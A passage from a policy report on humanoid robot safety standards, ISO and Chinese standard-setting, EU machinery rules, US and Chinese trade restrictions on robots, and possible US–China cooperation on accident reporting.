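Machine safety standards recognise three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, which makes a walking robot fall. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, so a humanoid could sit down first. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the robot could stand still and keep balancing. Categories 1 and 2 avoid the immediate fall only if the motors and controller still work.

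*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) covers the part of humanoid safety that engineers can already certify. The researchers put a conventional safety system around a humanoid's work area, with a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone passing through), an emergency stop and a wireless link. Its components can meet the strictest safety level normally used for machinery, which allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The system can therefore deliver a stop command very reliably, but it can't ensure that the robot reaches a safe position when the command arrives, which the researchers identify as the remaining gap.

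For now, the simplest safeguard is to keep people out of the area where a robot could fall. A robot 1.8 m tall needs a clear space with a radius of at least 1.8 m, plus the length of an outstretched arm and some room to slide. That is practical in a warehouse but not in most homes.

For the remaining work, Prather proposes that ASTM, the IEEE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to measure stability, and that ISO and the American National Standards Institute set rules for how a robot should behave when it loses balance. Novanta, an American components supplier in the ISO group, describes a similar preference for defining safe outcomes and letting makers decide how to achieve them. For example, the standard might require that a robot not fall onto anyone after a single fault, but let the maker choose whether it kneels, uses backup motors or keeps its distance.

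### Who takes part

More than 120 experts from 17 countries take part in Working Group 12, which is writing ISO 25785-1. The group met in Boston in July 2025, in Barcelona that October and in Seoul in early 2026. Fewer experts attend any one meeting, and Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, puts attendance in Barcelona at 40 to 50.

The public accounts don't list the countries or companies involved. Novanta has confirmed that it has a seat, but there is no similar confirmation for Unitree, AgiBot, Figure or Tesla. China and the United States both belong to the parent committee on robotics, so both can nominate experts and vote on the drafts. But it is unclear whether the companies that make most of the world's humanoids are helping to write the rules for them. Publishing each expert's employer would show whether they are, and whether one country's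 makers dominate.

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, A3 president Jeff Burnstein said that "countries working together on standards development is important," according to Zhang. When asked, he said he thought shared challenges gave the United States and China an opportunity to cooperate. Burnstein has reasons to want this, since A3 publishes the American robot safety standard and has 40 to 50 Chinese companies among its nearly 1,500 members. He announced no agreement, but his comments show that an American industry leader could publicly support joint safety work while also calling for the United States to regain its lead.

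A second forum opened in February 2026 at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications. *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设* (张 and 崔, 2026) reports that nearly 400 experts from 43 countries, including the United States, attended the ITU embodied AI group's October meeting in Hangzhou, its first outside Geneva. Such groups normally do preparatory work for standards and don't issue them. A second forum brings in more countries, but it also lets a government that loses an argument at ISO try again at the ITU.

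### HEIS 2026 beside the ISO drafts

ISO organises its robot safety work by hazard and place of use, whereas HEIS 2026, China's plan for national humanoid standards, follows the whole supply chain from sensors to finished robots. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped to draw it up, according to Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics*. AgiBot's co-founder said that nearly 80% of the factory tasks that people do well and conventional automation does badly depend on touch, and that the lack of common standards for touch sensors was hindering progress in robotics. The main purpose of a common sensor standard is commercial, since it would make robots cheaper, but it might also make them gentler.

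China has already completed some of the plan. By October 2026 its market regulator had approved six national humanoid standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). If the six are the ones China approved for drafting in April 2025, they took about 18 months, half the time planned for ISO 25785-1. The perception standard is voluntary, as the "T" in its GB/T number shows, and it doesn't test what happens when a robot falls.

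Chinese and US standards could converge most easily on physical hazards, because robots can injure people in the same ways in both countries. Both countries based their national standards for industrial arms on ISO 10218, and China also adopted the 2016 limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person. When China set up its humanoid committee, a vice-minister promised to align its work with international standards, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT sets up standardization committee for humanoid robots*. Chinese officials also want other countries to adopt Chinese solutions. The two aims are compatible if China offers its tests to ISO and other countries find them sound.

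American and Chinese standards are more likely to diverge on data, software and identification. China's August 2026 draft would standardise robots' identity codes and the grading of their abilities, according to Xinhua. An American buyer might regard a Chinese identity system as a security risk, even if it made recalls easier. World Trade Organization rules generally require countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, but they also allow regulation for national security.

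### What a split would cost

The cost of meeting two standards depends on how many robots a company sells. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that having to assess a product under two European laws would have cost a typical small company up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE lobbies for the technology industry, so the figure is probably high, but it gives a rough idea of what a second set of tests and documents could cost.

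If meeting a second national standard cost €600,000, a maker that sold 100 robots in that market would spend an extra €6,000 per robot, about half the price of a Unitree G1. A maker that sold 10,000 would spend an extra €60 per robot. Separate national standards would therefore hurt small companies most and help the largest ones keep their lead.

Contradictory requirements would cost makers more than duplicate tests. A maker could probably handle some conflicts in software, for example if China required a robot to freeze after a fault and ISO required it to lower itself. But if one standard required a second controller and the other a different battery, the maker would need two designs, two sets of spare parts and more time before each launch. While Washington restricts foreign-made robots, few companies can sell new models in both countries, so much of this cost would fall on Chinese and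 American makers competing in Europe, South Korea and elsewhere.

### Europe's machinery law

European Union rules could lead US and Chinese exporters to meet the same requirements. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an earlier directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Machines must resist cyberattacks that could create a danger, and makers must supply security updates throughout a machine's expected life. A machine that keeps learning must stay within defined safety limits however its behaviour changes. If machine learning performs a safety function, the machine must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU government has approved for such work.

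For humanoids, a lot will depend on what counts as a safety function. A maker could use a vision-language-action (VLA) model to choose tasks and a conventional controller to stop the robot, then argue that the model has no safety role. That argument is weaker for the software that keeps the robot upright, because a fall can injure someone, and this software is often built with machine learning too. Makers may also claim that a model which stops learning before sale is exempt, because the regulation refers to "self-evolving" behaviour.

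The EU's AI Act would have added duties such as data quality and record-keeping for high-risk AI in products, including machinery, from August 2027. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones these duties to 2 August 2028 and removes machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. The AI Act's duties for certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, begin on 2 December 2027 and could affect a humanoid that recognises visitors' faces.

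Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* warns that the delay leaves workers without equivalent legal protection until the new requirements arrive. It also argues that a narrower definition of a safety component could leave out systems such as AI-supported braking. The European Union has already limited the definition to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and has excluded AI meant only for convenience or performance. A company can therefore have some influence over its legal duties by how it describes its product. Emergency braking should still count, but a company might present balance control as part of ordinary movement. The delay is less drastic than the warning suggests, because the postponed duties hadn't yet begun and the Machinery Regulation's own rules on machine learning start in January.

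The new law attributes the postponement to late technical standards and late national authorities, which supports the explanation that rule-making is slow with or without a race. Industry has made the same argument about the Machinery Regulation. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards weren't due until late 2026. IBF Solutions describes a similar request about control systems that learn. The EU doesn't appear to have agreed. In autumn 2026, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave the January date and listed cybersecurity and AI among the new requirements.

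Makers of self-balancing robots will have to comply with EU rules for at least 16 months before ISO 25785-1 is due. Until harmonised standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says, they have to assess risks against current technical standards and should also follow the latest science to avoid liability. Once ISO publishes its standard, the EU would still have to recognise the text before it could create a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies began work on their own version in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

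Some evidence suggests that export markets already influence Chinese robot makers. In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a range of industrial arms from the Chinese company Dobot met the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218:2025, and Dobot cited access to global markets as a reason for the tests. SGS was advertising its services when it reported the result, and the certificate doesn't cover the risk that the arms could injure someone. Still, Dobot paid to meet these requirements within about a year of the standard's publication. Humanoid makers will have the same incentive only if they expect to sell enough robots in Europe.

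### Would common standards make robots safer?

The strongest practical objection to international standards is that they will arrive too late. Makers are already selling humanoids in large numbers, and many of these robots could still be in use when ISO 25785-1 appears. But ISO can publish some parts early. It released its contact limits as a specification in 2016, nine years before adding them to the main standard, and companies used them in the meantime. ISO could similarly publish a method for measuring falls before its members agree on what result is acceptable. Buyers could then compare robots, which they can't reliably do from manufacturers' videos.

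Established companies may also shape a standard around their own products. They can afford to send engineers to meetings on three continents, while a small startup or a group representing theme park visitors probably can't. Novanta says the benefits of taking part include shaping standards and seeing market requirements early. A requirement for a particular backup motor would favour whoever already makes one. Defining outcomes instead of parts reduces this problem, and the 75% threshold makes it hard for one country's industry to control the result. However, companies can still influence how a laboratory tests the outcome, for example by having it push the robot only from directions in which their robots recover well. Public funding for independent engineers and consumer representatives would help balance the companies' influence. Excluding the companies would produce worse standards, because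 they know the technology best.

Learned behaviour is harder to test. A laboratory can test an emergency stop thousands of times, but it can't test every situation a robot might meet in a shop, and a later software update may change what the robot does. The ISO draft that comes closest to addressing this, *Humanoid robot datasets*, sets requirements for the data used to train and test robots, from planning to disposal. Better data should reduce mistakes, but meeting these requirements can't show that a particular robot will act safely.

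Engineers can partly avoid this difficulty by adding a separate, simpler controller that restricts speed and force or stops an arm when a person comes close, whatever the model commands. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor. On a humanoid, the controller also has to keep the robot standing and recognise dangers that involve little force, such as handing a child a hot drink. Standards can make many accidents rarer even if they don't cover every harmful action a robot might take.

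*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity and standards. It also found that standards were falling behind the technology.

Even a good standard has no effect if nobody requires or checks compliance. In the two-firm game described earlier, independent tests to a common standard could provide assurance, but if accidents cost the firms too little, each would still gain by ignoring a voluntary standard. European authorities can order an unsafe machine off the market, and a factory owner can refuse to buy one. In most American and Chinese shops and parks, compliance would depend on venues and rental companies asking for a certificate. An insurer could require them to ask, or a city could require a certificate before allowing a robot to perform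 in public.

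## Trade restrictions and talks between governments

Common tests matter most when robot makers can sell in each other's countries, but in the second half of 2026 the United States closed its market to most new foreign-made mobile robots. The two governments then agreed to talk about AI incidents. After that, China put export controls on some legged robots and on much of the software and know-how behind all legged robots.

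### What the American listing covers

Most electronic devices need an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC may not authorise new equipment on its Covered List of products and services that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026 it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The FCC (2026) said that a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it a formal finding the day before, and that the law required it to act on the finding.

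The entry applies to a robot that meets all four of these conditions, which Mondaq (2026) sets out in full:

1. It can move or navigate on the ground.
2. It works at a distance from a human operator, by following commands or responding to its sensors.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
4. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

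Humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots and delivery robots all meet these conditions. The FCC later confirmed that many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers do too (National Law Review, 2026). The entry excludes connected cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical robots, wheelchairs and stationary industrial arms. Cars and drones already had their own restrictions. An American factory can therefore still buy a new model of Chinese robot arm, but generally not a new model of Chinese humanoid.

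Whether a robot is "foreign-produced" depends on where it and its components are made, regardless of who owns the manufacturer. To count as American, a robot must be made in a US factory, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count towards the 65%, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), although a similar rule for defence purchases would count some of them. If a humanoid's components cost $20,000, more than $13,000 of that must be American, so an American company that used $8,000 of Chinese motors and gears would fail. A Chinese company could pass by building robots in Ohio from American parts.

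Lawyers disagree about how strict the test is, which matters a great deal to American companies that assemble robots from Chinese parts. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the procurement rule behind the test waives the 65% requirement for commercial off-the-shelf products, so assembling an off-the-shelf robot in the United States might be enough to pass. The National Law Review, citing FCC guidance, says every device must meet the 65% requirement.

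### Exemptions, old models and patches

A maker whose robot fails the test has until 1 January 2028 to ask the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, for conditional approval. The application covers the company's owners and directors, the origin of every component, and a dated plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Sidley adds that a company that breaks its commitments can lose the approval and be permanently barred from reapplying.

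Two early approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward* (2026). These approvals do not expire as long as the companies keep to their production plans and their products pass updated vetting. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) reports another approval for a floor cleaner from Matic Robots. Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to get approval, whatever it promises to build in the United States.

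Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on sale, and people who already own a robot can keep using it. The listing also doesn't affect federal government purchases, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers from modifying equipment on the Covered List, even equipment authorised earlier. Without an exception, a maker could not have fixed a security flaw in a robot already on sale. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) waived this ban until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers.

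The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so a maker could need a new authorisation to add a backup balance controller to a model already on sale, and the listing forbids new authorisations. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) reports that Intel obtained a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its chip factories, so the rules may restrict even maintenance.

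As a result, a Chinese robot with known weaknesses can stay on the American market if the FCC authorised it before the cutoff, while an improved successor from the same company can't enter. The older model will probably also stay on sale longer than it would if its maker could replace it.

### Does the listing require physical safety?

The FCC said it listed foreign robots because dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and because attackers could exploit the robots' network connections. The legal basis mentions the "safety" of Americans, but the notice connects this to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The finding also warns that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots", which could injure people.

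Neither the notice nor the definition limits a robot's force or speed, or requires it to stop safely or avoid falling on anyone. According to Mondaq, the application for a conditional approval mainly covers shareholders, suppliers and factory space, even when the product is a robot lawn mower with spinning blades. Applicants must state where they test their robots, but the required information doesn't include the results of any physical safety test.

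The content test doesn't measure cybersecurity either. An American-made robot that strangers could take over by Bluetooth would automatically be exempt from the listing, while a well-protected Korean one would need the Pentagon's permission. These outcomes are easier to explain if the listing is partly industrial policy. The finding describes conditional approvals as help for producers while they move manufacturing to the United States. The National Law Review notes that the FCC's performance plan for 2027 names robotics among the technologies in which the agency wants to win "the strategic competition with China".

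### The October finding on industrial robots

The factory arms that the FCC left out may face tariffs instead. On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. His proclamation imposed no tariffs or quotas. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the proclamation orders talks with trading partners, and that Trump may act after a report due around 26 April 2027.

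The investigation had lasted more than a year and also covered machine tools, industrial ovens and laser cutters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) reports that the department found the United States imports most types of robots and makes less of this equipment than it uses, while some of its own capacity sits idle. The department also raised cybersecurity concerns because the machines process sensitive data. But Trump is considering tariffs, quotas, fees and incentives to invest in American factories, which could make robots harder to hack only by changing where they come from.

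Tariffs could affect physical safety by raising prices. Mintz warns that they could make both new machines and replacement parts more expensive. A factory might then keep an old robot arm with weaker safety controls, or wait longer to replace a worn brake.

### China's export controls

China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced on 30 November 2026 that exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots, joints, software and technology from 29 December. The ministry says it is controlling these items because they have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The Standard's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, a Reuters report, suggests that China may want to use its near-monopoly in many robot supply chains as leverage.

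News reports disagree about whether the controls apply to humanoids. The Chinese text, reprinted in full in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), mostly settles the question. It controls any legged robot that reaches at least one of the following thresholds.

| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
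| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works reliably in extreme temperatures | at 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | at 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communications | radio or satellite | radio or satellite |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Length of jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

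"Radio" presumably means a long-range radio set, because almost every robot would need a licence if Wi-Fi counted. Unitree advertises its larger robot dog, the B2, as running at more than 6 metres per second (21.6 km/h), and that speed alone would be enough to require a licence. An analyst in Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* says many of the company's smaller robot dogs are unlikely to be affected.

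A note in the announcement exempts one-legged and two-legged robots, unless they can join together into a machine subject to the controls. An ordinary two-legged humanoid therefore needs no licence under this entry, even if it weighs 90 kg. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described the measure as a curb on advanced humanoids, but it also quoted UBTech as expecting no direct effect on its business. It is less clear how officials will treat a robot with two legs that end in wheels.

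A joint needs a licence if its maker designed it specifically for a controlled robot and it produces more than 200 newton metres of torque and more than 100 newton metres per kilogram of its weight. A 2 kg joint that produces 220 newton metres exceeds both limits, at 110 newton metres per kilogram. If it weighed 3 kg, it would produce about 73 newton metres per kilogram and need no licence.

The software and technology controls go much further because they cover all legged robots, including the humanoids whose hardware is exempt. The software includes robot operating systems, simulators, and systems for collecting data and training models. The ten kinds of technology include dexterous hands, sensors, movement control, and interaction with people. Only movement control has an exemption for basic research. A Chinese maker can therefore ship a finished humanoid to Germany without a licence,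 but it may need one to show a German partner how the robot keeps its balance.

### How the restrictions could affect safety

The American listing should reduce the number of new Chinese robots that strangers could take over in American homes and workplaces. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60–70% in a year after the earlier listing of DJI, the largest drone maker. Whether Americans are better protected depends on what they buy instead, and nobody has fairly compared the security of Chinese and American robots.

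The listing could also improve American companies' profits, and so perhaps their safety, by sparing them price competition from new Chinese models. But older Chinese models are still available at their old prices, so price competition will ease slowly. American makers that replace cheap Chinese parts will also have higher costs, which could offset much of the extra profit.

Whether a safety feature helps a robot pass the content test can depend on where the feature is made. Suppose a robot built in the United States has $20,000 of components, of which $12,400, or 62%, are American, so it fails. If its maker adds a $2,000 American backup controller, the American share rises to $14,400 out of $22,000, or 65.5%, and the robot passes. With a German controller at the same price, the share falls to 56%. The maker would therefore have a reason to choose the American controller even if the German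 one were better.

US import limits may hurt security research. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American developers rely heavily on Chinese-made robots in their work on embodied AI. The FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign-made robots that can enter for research and development from 4,000 to 40, which would leave outside researchers with fewer new models to take apart.

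China will soon require a licence to export operating systems designed for legged robots. The announcement has no exemption for security patches, whereas the United States deliberately allowed them. The ministry may decide that a routine update to a robot already abroad doesn't count as an export. If it does require a licence, owners could wait weeks for the fix to a flaw that attackers already know about, although the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet the rules. The control on movement technology could also discourage Chinese engineers from explaining to foreign colleagues how to make a robot fall gently.

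The restrictions have also provoked further restrictions. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China condemned the July listing and threatened to respond. The Chinese law firm Han Kun reports that the commerce ministry had taken several reciprocal measures against FCC actions by mid-August. Bloomberg also called the November controls tit-for-tat, though two analysts quoted in the press saw them as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which China leads. That effort could have extended to robots even without any American listing.

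Trade barriers are the clearest case in robotics of the two governments responding to each other in kind, but neither has lowered a safety requirement in response. The danger is indirect. Officials who describe every foreign robot as a threat may lead companies and investors to expect to lose more if a rival wins, and in the two-firm game a larger expected loss favours haste.

### The September agreement on AI incidents

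On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US government called this a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue.

The American name suggests that the main concern is the most powerful AI models. It is unclear whether either side has brought up the subject of robots, or whether the exchange planned for November led to any results. An AI-controlled robot injuring people could count as an AI incident under a broad definition, but a robot kicking a child during a preset dance routine probably wouldn't.

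The agreement didn't stop new restrictions. In November the United States limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips, and China announced its robot controls at the end of the month. The trade truce the two countries reached in 2025 runs only until January.

Robots do come up in two other sets of talks. According to Global Times (2026), China gave advance notice of its November measures to the governments with which it regularly discusses export controls, and offered to discuss the measures further. Trump's October proclamation also orders negotiations on imported robots, but with trading partners in general. Both sets of talks concern who may sell what to whom, not safety problems such as humanoids falling.

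### What worked at sea and in the air

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to follow the existing rules for avoiding collisions, stay clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions. It also banned mock attacks in which crews aimed guns and missiles at passing ships. The agreement didn't limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because both crews could see a violation when it happened. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and reviewed them at yearly meetings, mostly out of public view. Some incidents still occurred, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

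The agreement was workable because it was narrow, both navies had sailors at risk, and neither had to reveal secrets. It could be a good model for military robots that patrol near each other. It is a weaker model for robots in shops and factories, because a humanoid that injures a worker in Shenzhen doesn't harm Americans, who may never hear about it.

Civil aviation offers a closer parallel to the problem of unsafe products. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the operator's home country, and they may send representatives. The investigators aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

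The United States and China have cooperated on air crash investigations even when relations were poor. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators helped Chinese investigators examine the flight recorders. But three years later China still hadn't published a final report, so a duty to cooperate doesn't guarantee that the public learns the cause.

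The two countries also recognise parts of each other's aircraft approvals under a 2005 agreement and detailed rules from 2017. This reduces duplicate work, but approval is not automatic. China's C919 airliner, for example, entered service in 2023 with a Chinese certificate but no American one.

Aviation has advantages that robotics lacks. Americans fly on Chinese airlines and Chinese passengers fly on Boeings, so each government protects its own citizens by learning about the other's accidents. A crash is nearly impossible to hide. Each country has an aviation regulator with the expertise to judge the other's work, but neither has an agency that certifies humanoids. If trade restrictions divide the market further, fewer people in either country will work or live beside the other's robots, and each government will have less reason to learn about the other's accidents.

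### Four possible tools

The two governments could cooperate on physical safety without settling their arguments about espionage or trade. The tools below differ in how much each side would have to reveal.

| Tool | What a rival would learn | Who could verify it | Why either side would keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | how robots fail, and roughly how many are in use if the reports include operating hours | insurers, hospitals and courts | engineers learn from accidents their own company didn't have |
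| Mutual recognition of tests | test results, but not designs or source code | laboratories that retest the same robot | makers avoid paying for the same tests twice |
| Common certification | little directly, though the certifier would see designs and perhaps software | inspectors who buy certified robots and check them | one certificate opens several markets |
| Notification of serious accidents | that a particular model or part has a dangerous fault | journalists, victims' families and foreign owners of the same model | each side wants warnings from the other |

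A useful incident report would give the robot's model and software version, what it was doing, who or what controlled it, whether anyone pressed the stop button, and what happened next. The main obstacle to sharing such reports is that governments can use them against the companies that supply them, as the US government used published security flaws to justify the July listing. A Chinese maker that shared its accident records might provide evidence for further restrictions, and an American maker might worry about lawsuits.

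The United States has dealt with a similar problem in aviation since 1976 by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names before publishing anything, and people who report unintentional violations can avoid some penalties. A neutral organisation could collect reports of robot failures and publish how they happened without naming the makers. Engineers could learn from these reports, though buyers couldn't use them to compare brands. The scheme would be easier to accept if it left out security flaws, because intelligence agencies most want to know about those.

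Mutual recognition has become harder, as the United States and China each give up some of their ability to rely on the other's product checks. In 2025 the FCC began withdrawing recognition from test laboratories linked to the Chinese state. In August 2026 a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre reported that China's compulsory certification bodies had stopped commissioning certifiers in the United States to make follow-up inspections of factories, which check that a factory is still making the product that was tested.

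A small trial could avoid the political question of which laboratories to trust. One American and one Chinese laboratory could push the same ten robots in the same way, record how each one fell, and publish both sets of measurements. If the results agreed, regulators would know they could use either laboratory's data; otherwise, the test method would need more work. Certifiers in both countries already accept each other's test reports on many electrical products through the international IECEE scheme.

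**Common certification** requires the most trust. A certifier would need to examine circuit diagrams and perhaps the software that keeps the robot upright, and Chinese companies might need an export licence to share some of this. Both sides would find a certifier in a third country more acceptable than a Chinese or American one, and European certifiers already examine machines from both countries. But the certificate would have to cover physical safety alone, and it would not lead the Pentagon to give up its own review of foreign robots.

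The easiest first step would be for the two governments to notify each other of serious accidents. The duty could apply to deaths, permanent injuries and any case in which someone took over many robots at once. Within two or three days, each government would tell the other the robot's model, the software version, the part suspected of failing and what the maker had told its customers to do. The notices would be useful even if the two countries had few models in common, because their robots share parts. Many Chinese makers use Nvidia's chips, and American makers that use Chinese motors would want to know if a batch had failed.

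Fast contact between the two governments would matter most after a mass hijacking of robots. If malicious software spread through thousands of Chinese-made robots in American homes, US officials might suspect the Chinese government. Technical data from the manufacturer could help stop the attack and show how it began, although a message from Beijing wouldn't prove that the government was innocent. The governments could use the new AI incident channel for this if they agreed that it covered robots.

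Political channels between the two countries tend to close when they are most needed. China cancelled its regular talks with the US military on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Product safety agencies may be a better channel for notices about robot accidents. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has worked with Chinese officials since the 2000s on goods such as toys and fireworks, and neither government would gain much by withholding a standard form about a robot's faulty knee motor.
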